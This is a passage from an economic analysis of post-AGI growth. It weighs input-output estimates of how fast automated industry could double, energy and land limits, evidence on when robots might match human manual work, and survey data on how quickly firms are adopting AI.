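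The framework is less helpful on speed. Growiec and colleagues suggest that output could double every two to three years, as computing capacity does now. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect growth to rise towards 20 to 30 percent a year. They give this as the historical pace of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Both figures are based on computers, but hardware also includes cranes, kilns and power stations, and all US physical capital together grew by only 2.8 percent a year. If those other machines did not keep up, they would become the new bottleneck. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and the other equipment computers need will stay plentiful. A better estimate has to start from how quickly machines of every kind can make more machines.

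### A two-industry example

Imagine an economy that makes only steel and machinery, with robots (which count as machinery) doing all the work. The numbers are invented:

- Making $1 of steel a year takes $1 of installed machinery.
- Making $1 of machinery a year takes $0.75 of installed machinery and uses up $0.50 of steel.
- A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

To make $1 of machinery a year, the economy needs $0.75 of machinery in the machine factories and $0.50 in the steelworks, or $1.25 in total. Each dollar of installed machinery therefore produces 1/1.25 = $0.80 of new machinery a year. Ten cents of that replaces what wears out, and the rest is growth:

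Growth rate = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 a year

Doubling time = ln 2 / 0.70 = 0.693 / 0.70 ≈ 1.0 years

The logarithm appears because new machines start making others immediately, so growth compounds continuously. The economy reaches this rate only when 40 percent of its machinery makes steel and 60 percent makes machines, since any other split leaves some machinery idle.

If owners put half of all new machinery to uses that make neither steel nor machines, growth falls to 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 a year and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years. Delays also lengthen the doubling time. If owners reinvest everything but each new machine takes six months to start work, doubling takes 1.3 years, and with a two-year wait it takes 2.2.

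### The calculation for the US economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation with real data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 398 sectors, and companion tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out.

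Binder removes human labour, household consumption and exports, reinvests all output, and then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. In that mix, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. If labour cost nothing, this economy would double in 1.1 years.

Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock. He also assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre, built around a server with eight AI chips, can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. Adding these costs lengthens the doubling time only to 1.2 years, because robot manufacturing and data centres together make up about 2 percent of the economy's output. If both cost ten times as much, doubling would take 2.1 years.

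Further adjustments slow growth more. Each row of the table adds one to those above it, and the doubling times follow from the growth rates in the essay:

| Adjustment | Doubling time, machines run as today | Doubling time, machines run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
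| Waiting time for buildings and equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The often-quoted doubling time of about a year therefore describes an economy that consumes nothing. The calculation is otherwise cautious, because it assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets firms change their methods, for example by doing without offices, building lighter equipment that wears out sooner, or returning to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. The best supported of these changes is removing offices and other costs of employing people, which by itself gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

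The method has a good record on ordinary questions. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, used his tables in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). It is much harder to project an economy in which machinery has grown from 1 to 17 percent of output.

Binder's economy does not require complete physical AGI. Machines have to do the work of mines, building sites, factories and power stations, but people could still cut hair and look after children. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one production task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. The argument that displaced desk workers raise the ceiling on output uses the same reasoning, and both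 arguments assume that displaced workers can learn the new work. If output doubled every year, it would reach this limit in a little over four years.

### Chips, energy and land

In the later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives each industry its own construction delay and adds start-up time for chip plants, which are slow to build and depend on highly specialised equipment. The economy still doubles in about a year before consumption, although he assumes the fastest building times on record and no time for permits. The low cost of computing is weaker evidence against a chip bottleneck, because an input worth 0.5 percent of output can halt all other production if nothing can replace it. An input-output table also averages scarce machines, such as those that print circuits on the most advanced chips, with everything else their sector makes.

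The number of chips the economy would need is very uncertain, because Binder's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain comes from a range spanning four orders of magnitude. His pessimistic case covers only a tenfold increase. If thinking took a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, the $425,000 of equipment would replace about one worker. Few employers would pay that, so such a system would not count as AGI as defined here.

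Energy is a tighter limit than metals. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. If machines ran day and night and everything were reinvested, an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years, and a nuclear one in 1.4, not counting waiting times. Those figures use projected 2030 costs; at present costs, Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years. Metals matter less because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Even if mines for copper and similar metals needed two to three times as much equipment per tonne, growth would barely slow.

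The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Binder accepts the point for oil, so the disagreement is over how quickly an economy could switch to other resources. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reply in *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note, that shortages have never capped economic growth because people found substitutes or mined more efficiently. But people had decades to do so while the economy grew by a few percent a year. A thirtyfold increase takes about five doublings, so if GDP doubled every year, they would have about five years.

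Land would become scarce at about the same point if the energy came from solar farms. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Meeting the world's present energy use of about 20 trillion watts would take about 2 million square kilometres, or 1.3 percent of all land. After five doublings of energy use, the share would be over 40 percent. More efficient panels and electric motors would reduce the share, as would building at sea, but each further doubling of energy use would cancel a halving of the area needed.

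Sunlight and heat set a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, growth in physical output on Earth would have to slow within 10 to 13 years unless each unit of output took less energy. Explosive physical growth would therefore be temporary, even if the calculation is right.

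### Who would buy the output, and who would allow it

In the fastest-growing version of this economy, machines mostly make more machines. Investors would pay for that only if they expected someone eventually to want the output. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Countries and companies that fell behind would also have reason to reinvest, since machines can produce weapons as easily as houses. He finds that production and consumption would still double every 20 months if half of output went to consumers.

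People would probably want the new goods that machines produce, but they would also need money to buy them. Workers who lost their wages could buy them only if they owned some of the machines or received payments from those who did. Weak consumer demand is therefore most likely to slow growth where a few people own the machines and choose to invest less. An arms race could keep investment high even then, though most people would gain little from it.

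Regulation is harder to put into a growth model. Binder expects rules to slow the build-out but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for large economies than for small ones, because a small country with permissive laws would still have to buy chips and machine tools from countries that might refuse to sell them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a longer review of the arguments, lists regulation and production bottlenecks among nine objections and concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is not warranted.

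Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made a similar complaint about the whole calculation. They commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because the tables measure how fast machines could multiply if their owners wanted them to, and a forecast also needs the probability that owners will want this and governments will allow it.

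### Other estimates

Davidson and Hadshar also get an initial doubling time of about a year, using much simpler arithmetic. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (their note has billions, evidently by mistake), so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They reduce this to a year or less because AI could run factories better.

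As a check, they imagine a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short to build the factories needed for mass production, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. Elsewhere in the note, they say the first doublings would probably take "a few years", and they describe the work as rough.

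Davidson and Hadshar's result agrees with Binder's, but this is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting that they compare a factory's output with its capital. Their comparison also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, which Binder's tables include.

The forecasts differ more on what AI could do before robots take over physical work. Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from desk workers moving to manual jobs. The threefold gain looks much too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites data showing that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only a third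 of such differences to management, research, computing and education, the factors that AI could plausibly improve. Closing that third of the gap would raise output by about 17 percent.

For later years, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to build. They estimate that the doubling time halves after every one to five doublings. If it starts at one year and halves after every three, nine doublings take 5.25 years instead of nine. In the long run they think robots could double in days or weeks, since fruit flies and rats can. These animals show that such fast reproduction is physically possible, but robots would also have to build steelworks and other heavy industry. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any equipment that improved more slowly than robots could hold the rest back.

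MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, derive explosive industrial growth from faster research. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They expect AI to produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years once it can replace human researchers, and rapid industrial expansion to follow. Their argument depends on new technology, which Binder's calculation deliberately leaves out. It also requires software AGI to lead to good robots, because they define AGI by non-physical tasks. They expect slower progress in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments. Much of the work of improving robots and factories relies on such experiments, so their forecast is least certain for the technology most important to industrial growth.

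### Growth in the first ten years

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has far too many shops and offices, and too few machine factories, to grow that fast. In the two-industry example, suppose there are 100 units of machinery, 20 in steel and machine-building and 80 making consumer goods. Owners maintain the 80 so that living standards do not fall, and put all other new machinery into steel and machine-building. At first those 20 units produce 16 new ones a year and repairs use up 10, so the total grows by only 6 percent a year. The first doubling takes 3.6 years, the second 1.5 and the third 1.2. Growth approaches the maximum rate only after most of the machinery is making steel and machines.

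The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works through the same transition for 71 US sectors. Binder uses the output of electricity and other utilities as the measure of size, because everything needs energy and this sector expands more slowly than the others that matter for growth. With machines running day and night, he gets these times from the start of full automation:

| Share of output invested | Wait before new capital starts work | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
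|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and some, such as houses, are of little use for making steel. The time estimates assume that robots can do all the work from the first day and that a planner directs every investment perfectly. Real investors would hesitate and make mistakes. But Binder notes that firms will probably have begun shifting towards machinery and automation before robots can do everything, which would shorten the wait.

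For a ten-year forecast, the date of full automation matters even more than these differences. Suppose full automation arrives after five years of ordinary 2 percent growth. With half of output invested and a half-year wait, energy output would be about 2.7 times its starting level after ten years, an average growth of 10 to 11 percent a year. With 30 percent invested and a one-year wait, energy output would less than double in the five years after automation, and growth over the full ten years would average about 8 percent a year at most. A forecaster who assumed yearly doublings from the first day of full automation would get a 35-fold increase and average growth of 43 percent a year. If full automation came in year nine, even perfect planning could not double energy output before the forecast ended.

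None of these figures is a forecast of GDP. Binder does not try to convert physical output into GDP, because prices would change too much. If machinery, materials and buildings made up half of all spending and their output doubled while everything else stayed the same, GDP would rise by 40 to 50 percent. The effect would shrink as the share of spending on these goods fell.

Physical output and GDP would probably move most closely together early in the transition. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers, so these goods would take a larger share of spending. Later, as machines made physical goods cheap, that share might fall, and GDP growth could slow even while the number of machines kept doubling.

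## Whether capable robots would soon follow capable software

The fastest growth forecasts start when robots can do most manual work. Between software AGI and that point, physical work would limit output, and forecasts that count only software would be the relevant ones. That period would be brief if capable robots arrived two years after software AGI, but it could also last thirty years.

### The case for a short delay

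Binder makes the most direct case that capable robots would soon follow. Software AGI could do any remote job, and some of those jobs involve operating machines. People have handled radioactive material remotely since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery this way. Binder thinks the machines are good enough, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century and lacked only a controller that could see and think. The profits would also be large, because a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

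The blog Second Thoughts also expects highly capable robots "within a few years at most" of AI that can do most knowledge work, partly because such AI could speed up robotics research. It calls this reasoning "handwaving" and expresses uncertainty about how fast robot hardware is improving.

### Is operating a robot another remote job?

If "any remote job" includes surgery and crane driving, software AGI can operate robots by definition. But very few remote jobs are like that. If an AI could replace every accountant, programmer and call centre worker, most people would say software AGI had arrived, even if the AI could not button a shirt with a robot's grippers. Including surgery and crane driving shortens the delay between software AGI and capable robots only because it dates software AGI later, after AI has solved much of robotics.

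Binder replies that the skills overlap, since remote work such as mechanical engineering and animation requires spatial reasoning and physical prediction. But so far the skills have developed at very different rates. Binder notes that AI has produced original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems, while his examples of robot dexterity are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, underlies Bara's model. Moravec attributed it to evolution, which refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The paradox is a reason to expect capable robots to come after capable software, but it doesn't establish how long the delay would be. In Bara's model, the delay can be anywhere from under 7 to about 80 years.

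Current robots offer a partial test of whether general knowledge carries over to movement. Many use a vision-language-action model, which starts as a model trained on images and text from the web and then learns to output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes an experiment with π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Data from other robots and places mattered more for work in unfamiliar homes. Knowing what an object is helps a robot find it, but apparently does much less to help the robot handle it.

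A newer model from the same company makes better use of general knowledge. *π0.7* (2026) describes a second model, trained on web images and video, that generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The robot then moves to match the picture. These pictures were critical when researchers asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had practised.

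Slow computation is a smaller obstacle. Large models run only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second. π0.7 therefore plans 50 movements at once and replaces the plan after 15 or 25 of them, which on most of its robots means two or three new plans a second. That is fast enough to fold a shirt, but perhaps not to catch a falling glass.

### What robots could do in late 2026

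Robot videos are poor evidence of what robots can do, because companies choose what to film and people sometimes control the robots remotely. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) adds that people assume a humanoid robot is more capable than a robot arm doing the same dance.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, assessed robots on 14 tasks by their reliability, speed and ability to cope with new objects and places. In February 2026, robots were in full commercial use for only two of the tasks: picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. Two more, food delivery and carrying people around buildings, had reached limited trials. Robots could do three others, including folding laundry, reasonably well in controlled tests. The remaining seven, including cleaning a kitchen and assembling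 flat-pack furniture, were far from practical use.

More recent results come from company trials in factories and homes, described in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) covers the Robot Olympics, a list of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in 2025. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports tests in simulated kitchens.

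| Work | Success rate | Speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Over 99% | Close to human | Amazon's fixed arm, in an area without people |
| Folding towels for commercial laundries | 99% accepted | About 60% of human speed, on napkins | Uniform items, over 200,000 towels in three months |
| Separating fabric in clothing factories | 97% | – | One product and one type of fabric |
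| Repetitive work at an electronics factory | 2,283 tasks without an error | About 13 seconds a task | A single eight-hour trial |
| Folding a shirt with an unfamiliar robot | 80% | – | π0.7, which had practised folding on other robots |
| Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | – | Robots from the company Figure, trained on these tasks elsewhere |
| Robot Olympics tasks | 52% | 4 to 10 times as long as a person, on nearly all tasks | Physical Intelligence trained robots on the individual tasks |
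| New household tasks with several steps | 16.5% | – | Simulation only |

The tasks differ too much to rank precisely, but robots clearly succeed most often where conditions are most predictable. Most of these figures come from companies reporting on their own robots. Even the error-free shift is weaker evidence than it seems, since a robot that averaged three mistakes a shift would still get through about 5 percent of its shifts without one.

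Laboratory benchmarks can be misleading too. Kadam and Parsa cite evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), moving the camera or changing the starting positions usually reduces performance more than changing the lighting does. Benchmarks for general-purpose robots also focus on performance in unfamiliar conditions and mostly leave out speed, repeatability and safety.

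Rivière and Denain consider slow speed a lesser problem, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. They think the main obstacle is transfer, which means coping with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Understanding AI describes a robot from the company Galbot that picks boxes in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per item and needed training on each new product, although the company said that this took only five minutes and that newer robots were twice as fast.

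Robots' ability to apply learned skills to new tasks improved quickly during 2026. In August, two companies announced models that could learn a new task from a single demonstration. Researchers also used spoken instructions to guide a robot running π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task missing from its robot training data. They then trained a model on recordings of such coaching so that it could instruct the robot, and on five new tasks the robot did about as well with this model as with a live human coach. Software AGI could take over the coaching, so this is some of the best evidence that capable robots would soon follow it.

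Businesses still have to adapt robots to each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual cycle of collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it and using the failures to decide what to collect next. One customer spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of parts used to build the robot itself. Another has a wheel loader working commercially in Utah with nobody inside. But Physical Intelligence warns that robotic surgery, construction and warehouse automation would each take "an entire company".

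### Bodies, hands and touch

The shirt-folding experiment also tests whether better control would be enough. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' practice at controlling robots remotely, tried to fold a shirt with the same unfamiliar robot. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, almost exactly the model's rate.

This supports Binder in one way, because the AI controlled the robot about as well as skilled people did. But even with people controlling it, the robot failed one time in five at a task most adults can do easily with their own hands. The operators were new to this robot and would have improved with practice. The rest of the gap probably comes from the equipment, since the robot had simple two-jaw grippers and remote operators generally cannot feel what a machine is touching.

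Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that many jobs do not need a human-like hand, but weaker evidence about work done by feel, such as reaching behind a panel to connect a cable. Some robots are gaining better senses, such as the humanoid described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips.

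Robots also have to last through a working day. Understanding AI quotes a robotics analyst who said in July 2026 that the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could work for 5 to 15 minutes before needing 10 minutes to cool down. However, the G1 is a cheap model, and wheeled robots and fixed arms avoid many of the problems of legs.

Bayesian Investor also expects capable robots soon, but for nearly the opposite reason to Binder. In this view, robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data, so ordinary hardware engineering is the main constraint. Software AGI would remove the main obstacle if Binder is right, but if Bayesian Investor is right, it would help mostly by making engineers more productive, though robots might arrive just as soon.

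### Data and experiments

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Robots have no comparable record of physical contact, because a video of someone tightening a bolt does not record how hard they turned it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) concludes that the speed of progress will depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data.

Companies are gathering this data quickly. Kadam and Parsa report that Physical Intelligence trained π0, an earlier model, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and that a more recent model from another developer used 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used 100,000 hours of real robot data, or about fifty years of full-time work. Its model is the only one that beat ZimaBlue in the kitchen simulation.

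Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that collects data on human behaviour, which the company built after outside suppliers failed to meet its standards. In tests in unfamiliar homes, a model trained with this data completed 56 percent of tasks, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without it. ZimaBlue used only 6,000 hours of robot data, but much more training on ordinary video raised its success rate on new multi-step tasks from about 3 percent to 16.5 percent. Software AGI could speed up this progress by sorting and labelling video, but ZimaBlue still failed about five times out of six on the new tasks.

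Software AGI could probably speed up simulation more than any other part of robotics, because writing a simulator takes mainly programming and physics. Figure trained its robot's balance and movement entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 virtual environments running at once. Handling objects is harder to simulate. One robotics executive told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a pillow or a bag of crisps changes shape when a robot grips it.

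Engineers eventually have to test real machines. An older Understanding AI article, *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, notes that forecasts of fast progress in robotics assume that intelligence limits research more than real-world experiments do. How well that assumption holds depends on the experiment. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure. At a minute each, one robot would need three weeks, but 100 robots could finish in five hours. Adding robots doesn't speed up wear tests in the same way, because finding out whether a joint lasts 5,000 hours of normal use takes about seven months however many are running. Engineers can sometimes shorten this by testing under heavier loads.

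After thousands of steps, a circuit board in the legs of some of Agility Robotics' humanoid robots had bent so much that a cable came loose whenever the robots crouched, and they fell over. Software AGI might find the cause sooner, but the fault appeared only after long use.

### Reliability and safety

Long jobs require much higher reliability at each step than short ones. Suppose a robot does each step correctly 98 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes. It would finish a 20-step job 67 percent of the time, but a 200-step job less than 2 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would finish the 200-step job 82 percent of the time. Recognising and correcting mistakes would help even more, and software AGI should be good at that.

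Safety precautions would delay robots in homes and hospitals more than in factories, where firms can keep people away from the machines. A humanoid with legs can fall on someone if its motors stop, so Agility keeps its working robots inside enclosures. BMW added barriers and partitions for a ten-month trial in which a Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The company 1X, which plans to put humanoids in homes, told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children could not join its tests.

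Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology used in working robots within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. Self-driving cars are the usual example of this delay. In 2015, the head of Google's project said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. By 2026, the project's successor, Waymo, had driverless taxis in 11 cities, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car.

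The comparison with driverless cars probably overstates the delay after software AGI. Driverless cars have struggled especially with rare and confusing situations, which a system with human-level understanding should handle better. Their operators would still face legal opposition and have to maintain a fleet of vehicles. Dropping a towel is also much less dangerous than crashing a car, so many robots could start work with a higher failure rate.

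### Money

Investors are already funding the development of capable robots. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company was seeking to raise at least $1 billion in October 2026. This funding could shorten the delay between capable software and capable robots, because robotics can advance while software AGI is still being developed.

But a robot has to work well before it is very profitable. Aitu, the company behind the fabric-handling robots in the table, estimates that each could pay for itself in about 18 months, 13 times Binder's six weeks. Binder assumes that developers have already solved the technical problems, since his robot costs less than many current models and fully replaces a person 24 hours a day. A strong profit motive is a good reason to expect firms to buy such robots quickly, but it is weaker evidence that engineers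 can build them soon.

### When robots might match people

Some forecasts of capable robots give a date, while others give a delay after software AGI. A forecaster who expects software AGI in 2050 could accept both Binder's argument and a prediction that robots will not match people for decades.

| Forecast | When made | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | Robots match a typical person at general work around 2030 |
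| Binder | August 2026 | AGI could operate robots when it arrives, in 2030 or 2050, though building enough of them would take several years |
| Second Thoughts | – | Capable robots within a few years of AI that can do most knowledge work |
| Understanding AI | August 2026 | Humanoids need many years, "maybe even decades", to overcome their main problems |
| Rodney Brooks | 2025 | Humanoids will not take over people's manual work for decades |

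Gulf Today's *Tech gurus say human like robots are next big thing* (2025) quotes Brooks as calling the idea that this could happen sooner "pure fantasy thinking". People who sell robots or their components also disagree among themselves. TechSpot quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that humanoid technology is "just around the corner". In Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, doubts that humanoids will be in homes in the foreseeable future.

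A delay of a few years seems plausible for factories and warehouses, where firms can design the workplace around the robot and current systems already do some jobs reliably. A delay of ten years or more would not be surprising for repairs, care and work on changing building sites. Growth could speed up before robots could do these harder jobs, but output probably would not double every year, because an economy that builds its own machines also needs construction and maintenance.

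Most of these forecasters do not name a result that would change their minds, but their arguments suggest some. A new method that went from first demonstration to unsupervised work across many different jobs in three or four years would count against Brooks's ten-year rule. Rivière and Denain say that people should not assume transfer unless a test shows it, so robots that worked reliably with new objects in unfamiliar buildings would answer their main doubt. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of challenges, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

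Bayesian Investor's forecast is the easiest to check. Jones had suggested that machines might not do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires, and thinks this disagreement explains nearly all of the difference between their growth forecasts. If robots still can't rewire old buildings in the early 2030s, the case for a short delay between capable software and capable robots will be much weaker, unless software AGI is also late.

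## How fast software AI would have to spread

Until robots can do most manual work, scarce physical work would hold output to about 2.66 times today's level even with software AGI, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. That is a gain in level. How much growth it brings depends on how long firms take to put the software to use. If they took 10 years and the gain arrived evenly, it would add 10.3 percent a year:

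2.66^(1/10) = 1.103

| Years until full use | Growth added by a 2.66-fold gain | Growth added by a 1.85-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.6% a year | 13.1% a year |
| 10 | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 2.1% |

The smaller gain is the maximum if software could do 46 percent of work instead of 62.4 percent. Two forecasters who agree about what software AGI could do may still differ threefold on growth if one expects firms to take 10 years to adopt it and the other expects 30.

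### The S-shaped curve

The share of firms using a new technology usually follows an S-curve over time. A few firms try it first. Adoption speeds up as prices fall and suppliers fix the early faults, which leads other firms to copy them, and it slows again when only reluctant firms are left.

The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve, on which the odds grow by the same percentage every year. The odds are the share of work that people do with AI divided by the share they do without it. If the odds start at 1 to 9 (10 percent of work done with AI) and double each year, the share done with AI rises to 18, 31, 47, 64 and then 78 percent.

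Korinek and colleagues use this curve for the diffusion share. Their three scenarios all start at 10 percent in mid-2026, then diverge. The scenarios end in 2030, but extending the curves shows the pace each implies. The last column spreads the 2.66-fold gain along each curve, with the simplifying assumption that each extra percentage point of adoption raises output by the same percentage.

| Scenario | Diffusion share at the start of 2030 | Yearly growth in the odds | Share reaches 50% | Share reaches 90% | Growth added in the fastest year |
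|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 26% | End of 2035 | Mid-2045 | 6% |
| Substantial | 40% | 67% | Autumn 2030 | Early 2035 | 13% |
| Extreme | 60% | 110% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 | 20% |

The forecasts of small gains mostly assume something like the first row. Aghion and Bunel assume that firms automate half of exposed tasks after ten years, and the modest curve reaches 53 percent ten years after its start. Acemoglu is more pessimistic, with 23 percent after a decade, a level the modest curve passes in late 2030. At the other end, Epoch AI's estimate for remote work assumes that AI takes over all such work but gives no date, and GATE assumes that firms need no time to reorganise.

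Diffusion also accounts for more of the difference between the Anthropic scenarios and the present than any other input. In the extreme scenario, the diffusion share grows sixfold between mid-2026 and 2030, while the share of tasks AI affects grows 3.6-fold and the saving on each task (in logarithms) grows 1.8-fold.

### How widely firms use AI now

The best record of business AI use in the US is a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses in September 2023 said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, rising to about 10 percent by late 2025. The Census Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and this change in wording raised the share to about 18 percent. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent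 around the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The two series cannot be joined, but in both, the odds that a business uses AI grew by about 66 percent a year, almost exactly the pace of the substantial scenario. AI use is growing faster among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts businesses with at least 250 employees, where use rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. At that rate the odds roughly double each year, which is close to the extreme scenario. The next readings may be harder to interpret, because since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.

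Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but 56.2 percent of employment, according to the trade publication TechInformed, which reports a Federal Reserve comparison of surveys. TechInformed says this is why one survey finds that 18 percent of firms use AI while another, weighted by employment, finds 78 percent. Firm size can explain only part of that gap, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own survey by employment and gets 32 percent.

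Much of the rest probably depends on who answers the survey. In professional services, about 33 percent of firms report using AI, compared with 62 percent of workers, and employers may not think of employees who draft emails with a chatbot. Among the general public, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a survey in which 55 percent of people had used AI by August 2025, a faster early uptake than that of personal computers or the internet.

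None of these surveys measures the diffusion share, because they count a firm as a user whether it gives AI one task or a thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

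Korinek and colleagues chose a starting point of 10 percent, well below the 18 percent of firms that use AI, because users apply it to few tasks and only some of the time. The figure is a judgement, and the growth each scenario requires depends on it. If the true share in mid-2026 were 5 percent, the odds would have to double every year just to reach the substantial scenario's 40 percent by 2030.

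### Spending on AI and productivity from using it

A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not anyone later uses it to do useful work. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates that software, computers, data centres and their power supply contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026. The contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because much of the equipment comes from abroad. When a US company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing.

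Productivity gains from using AI would instead appear as more output per hour in the firms that use it. Soto and colleagues grouped US industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Output per hour has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. A widening gap between the groups' growth rates would be better evidence of an effect from AI than one quarter of strong productivity growth across the whole economy.

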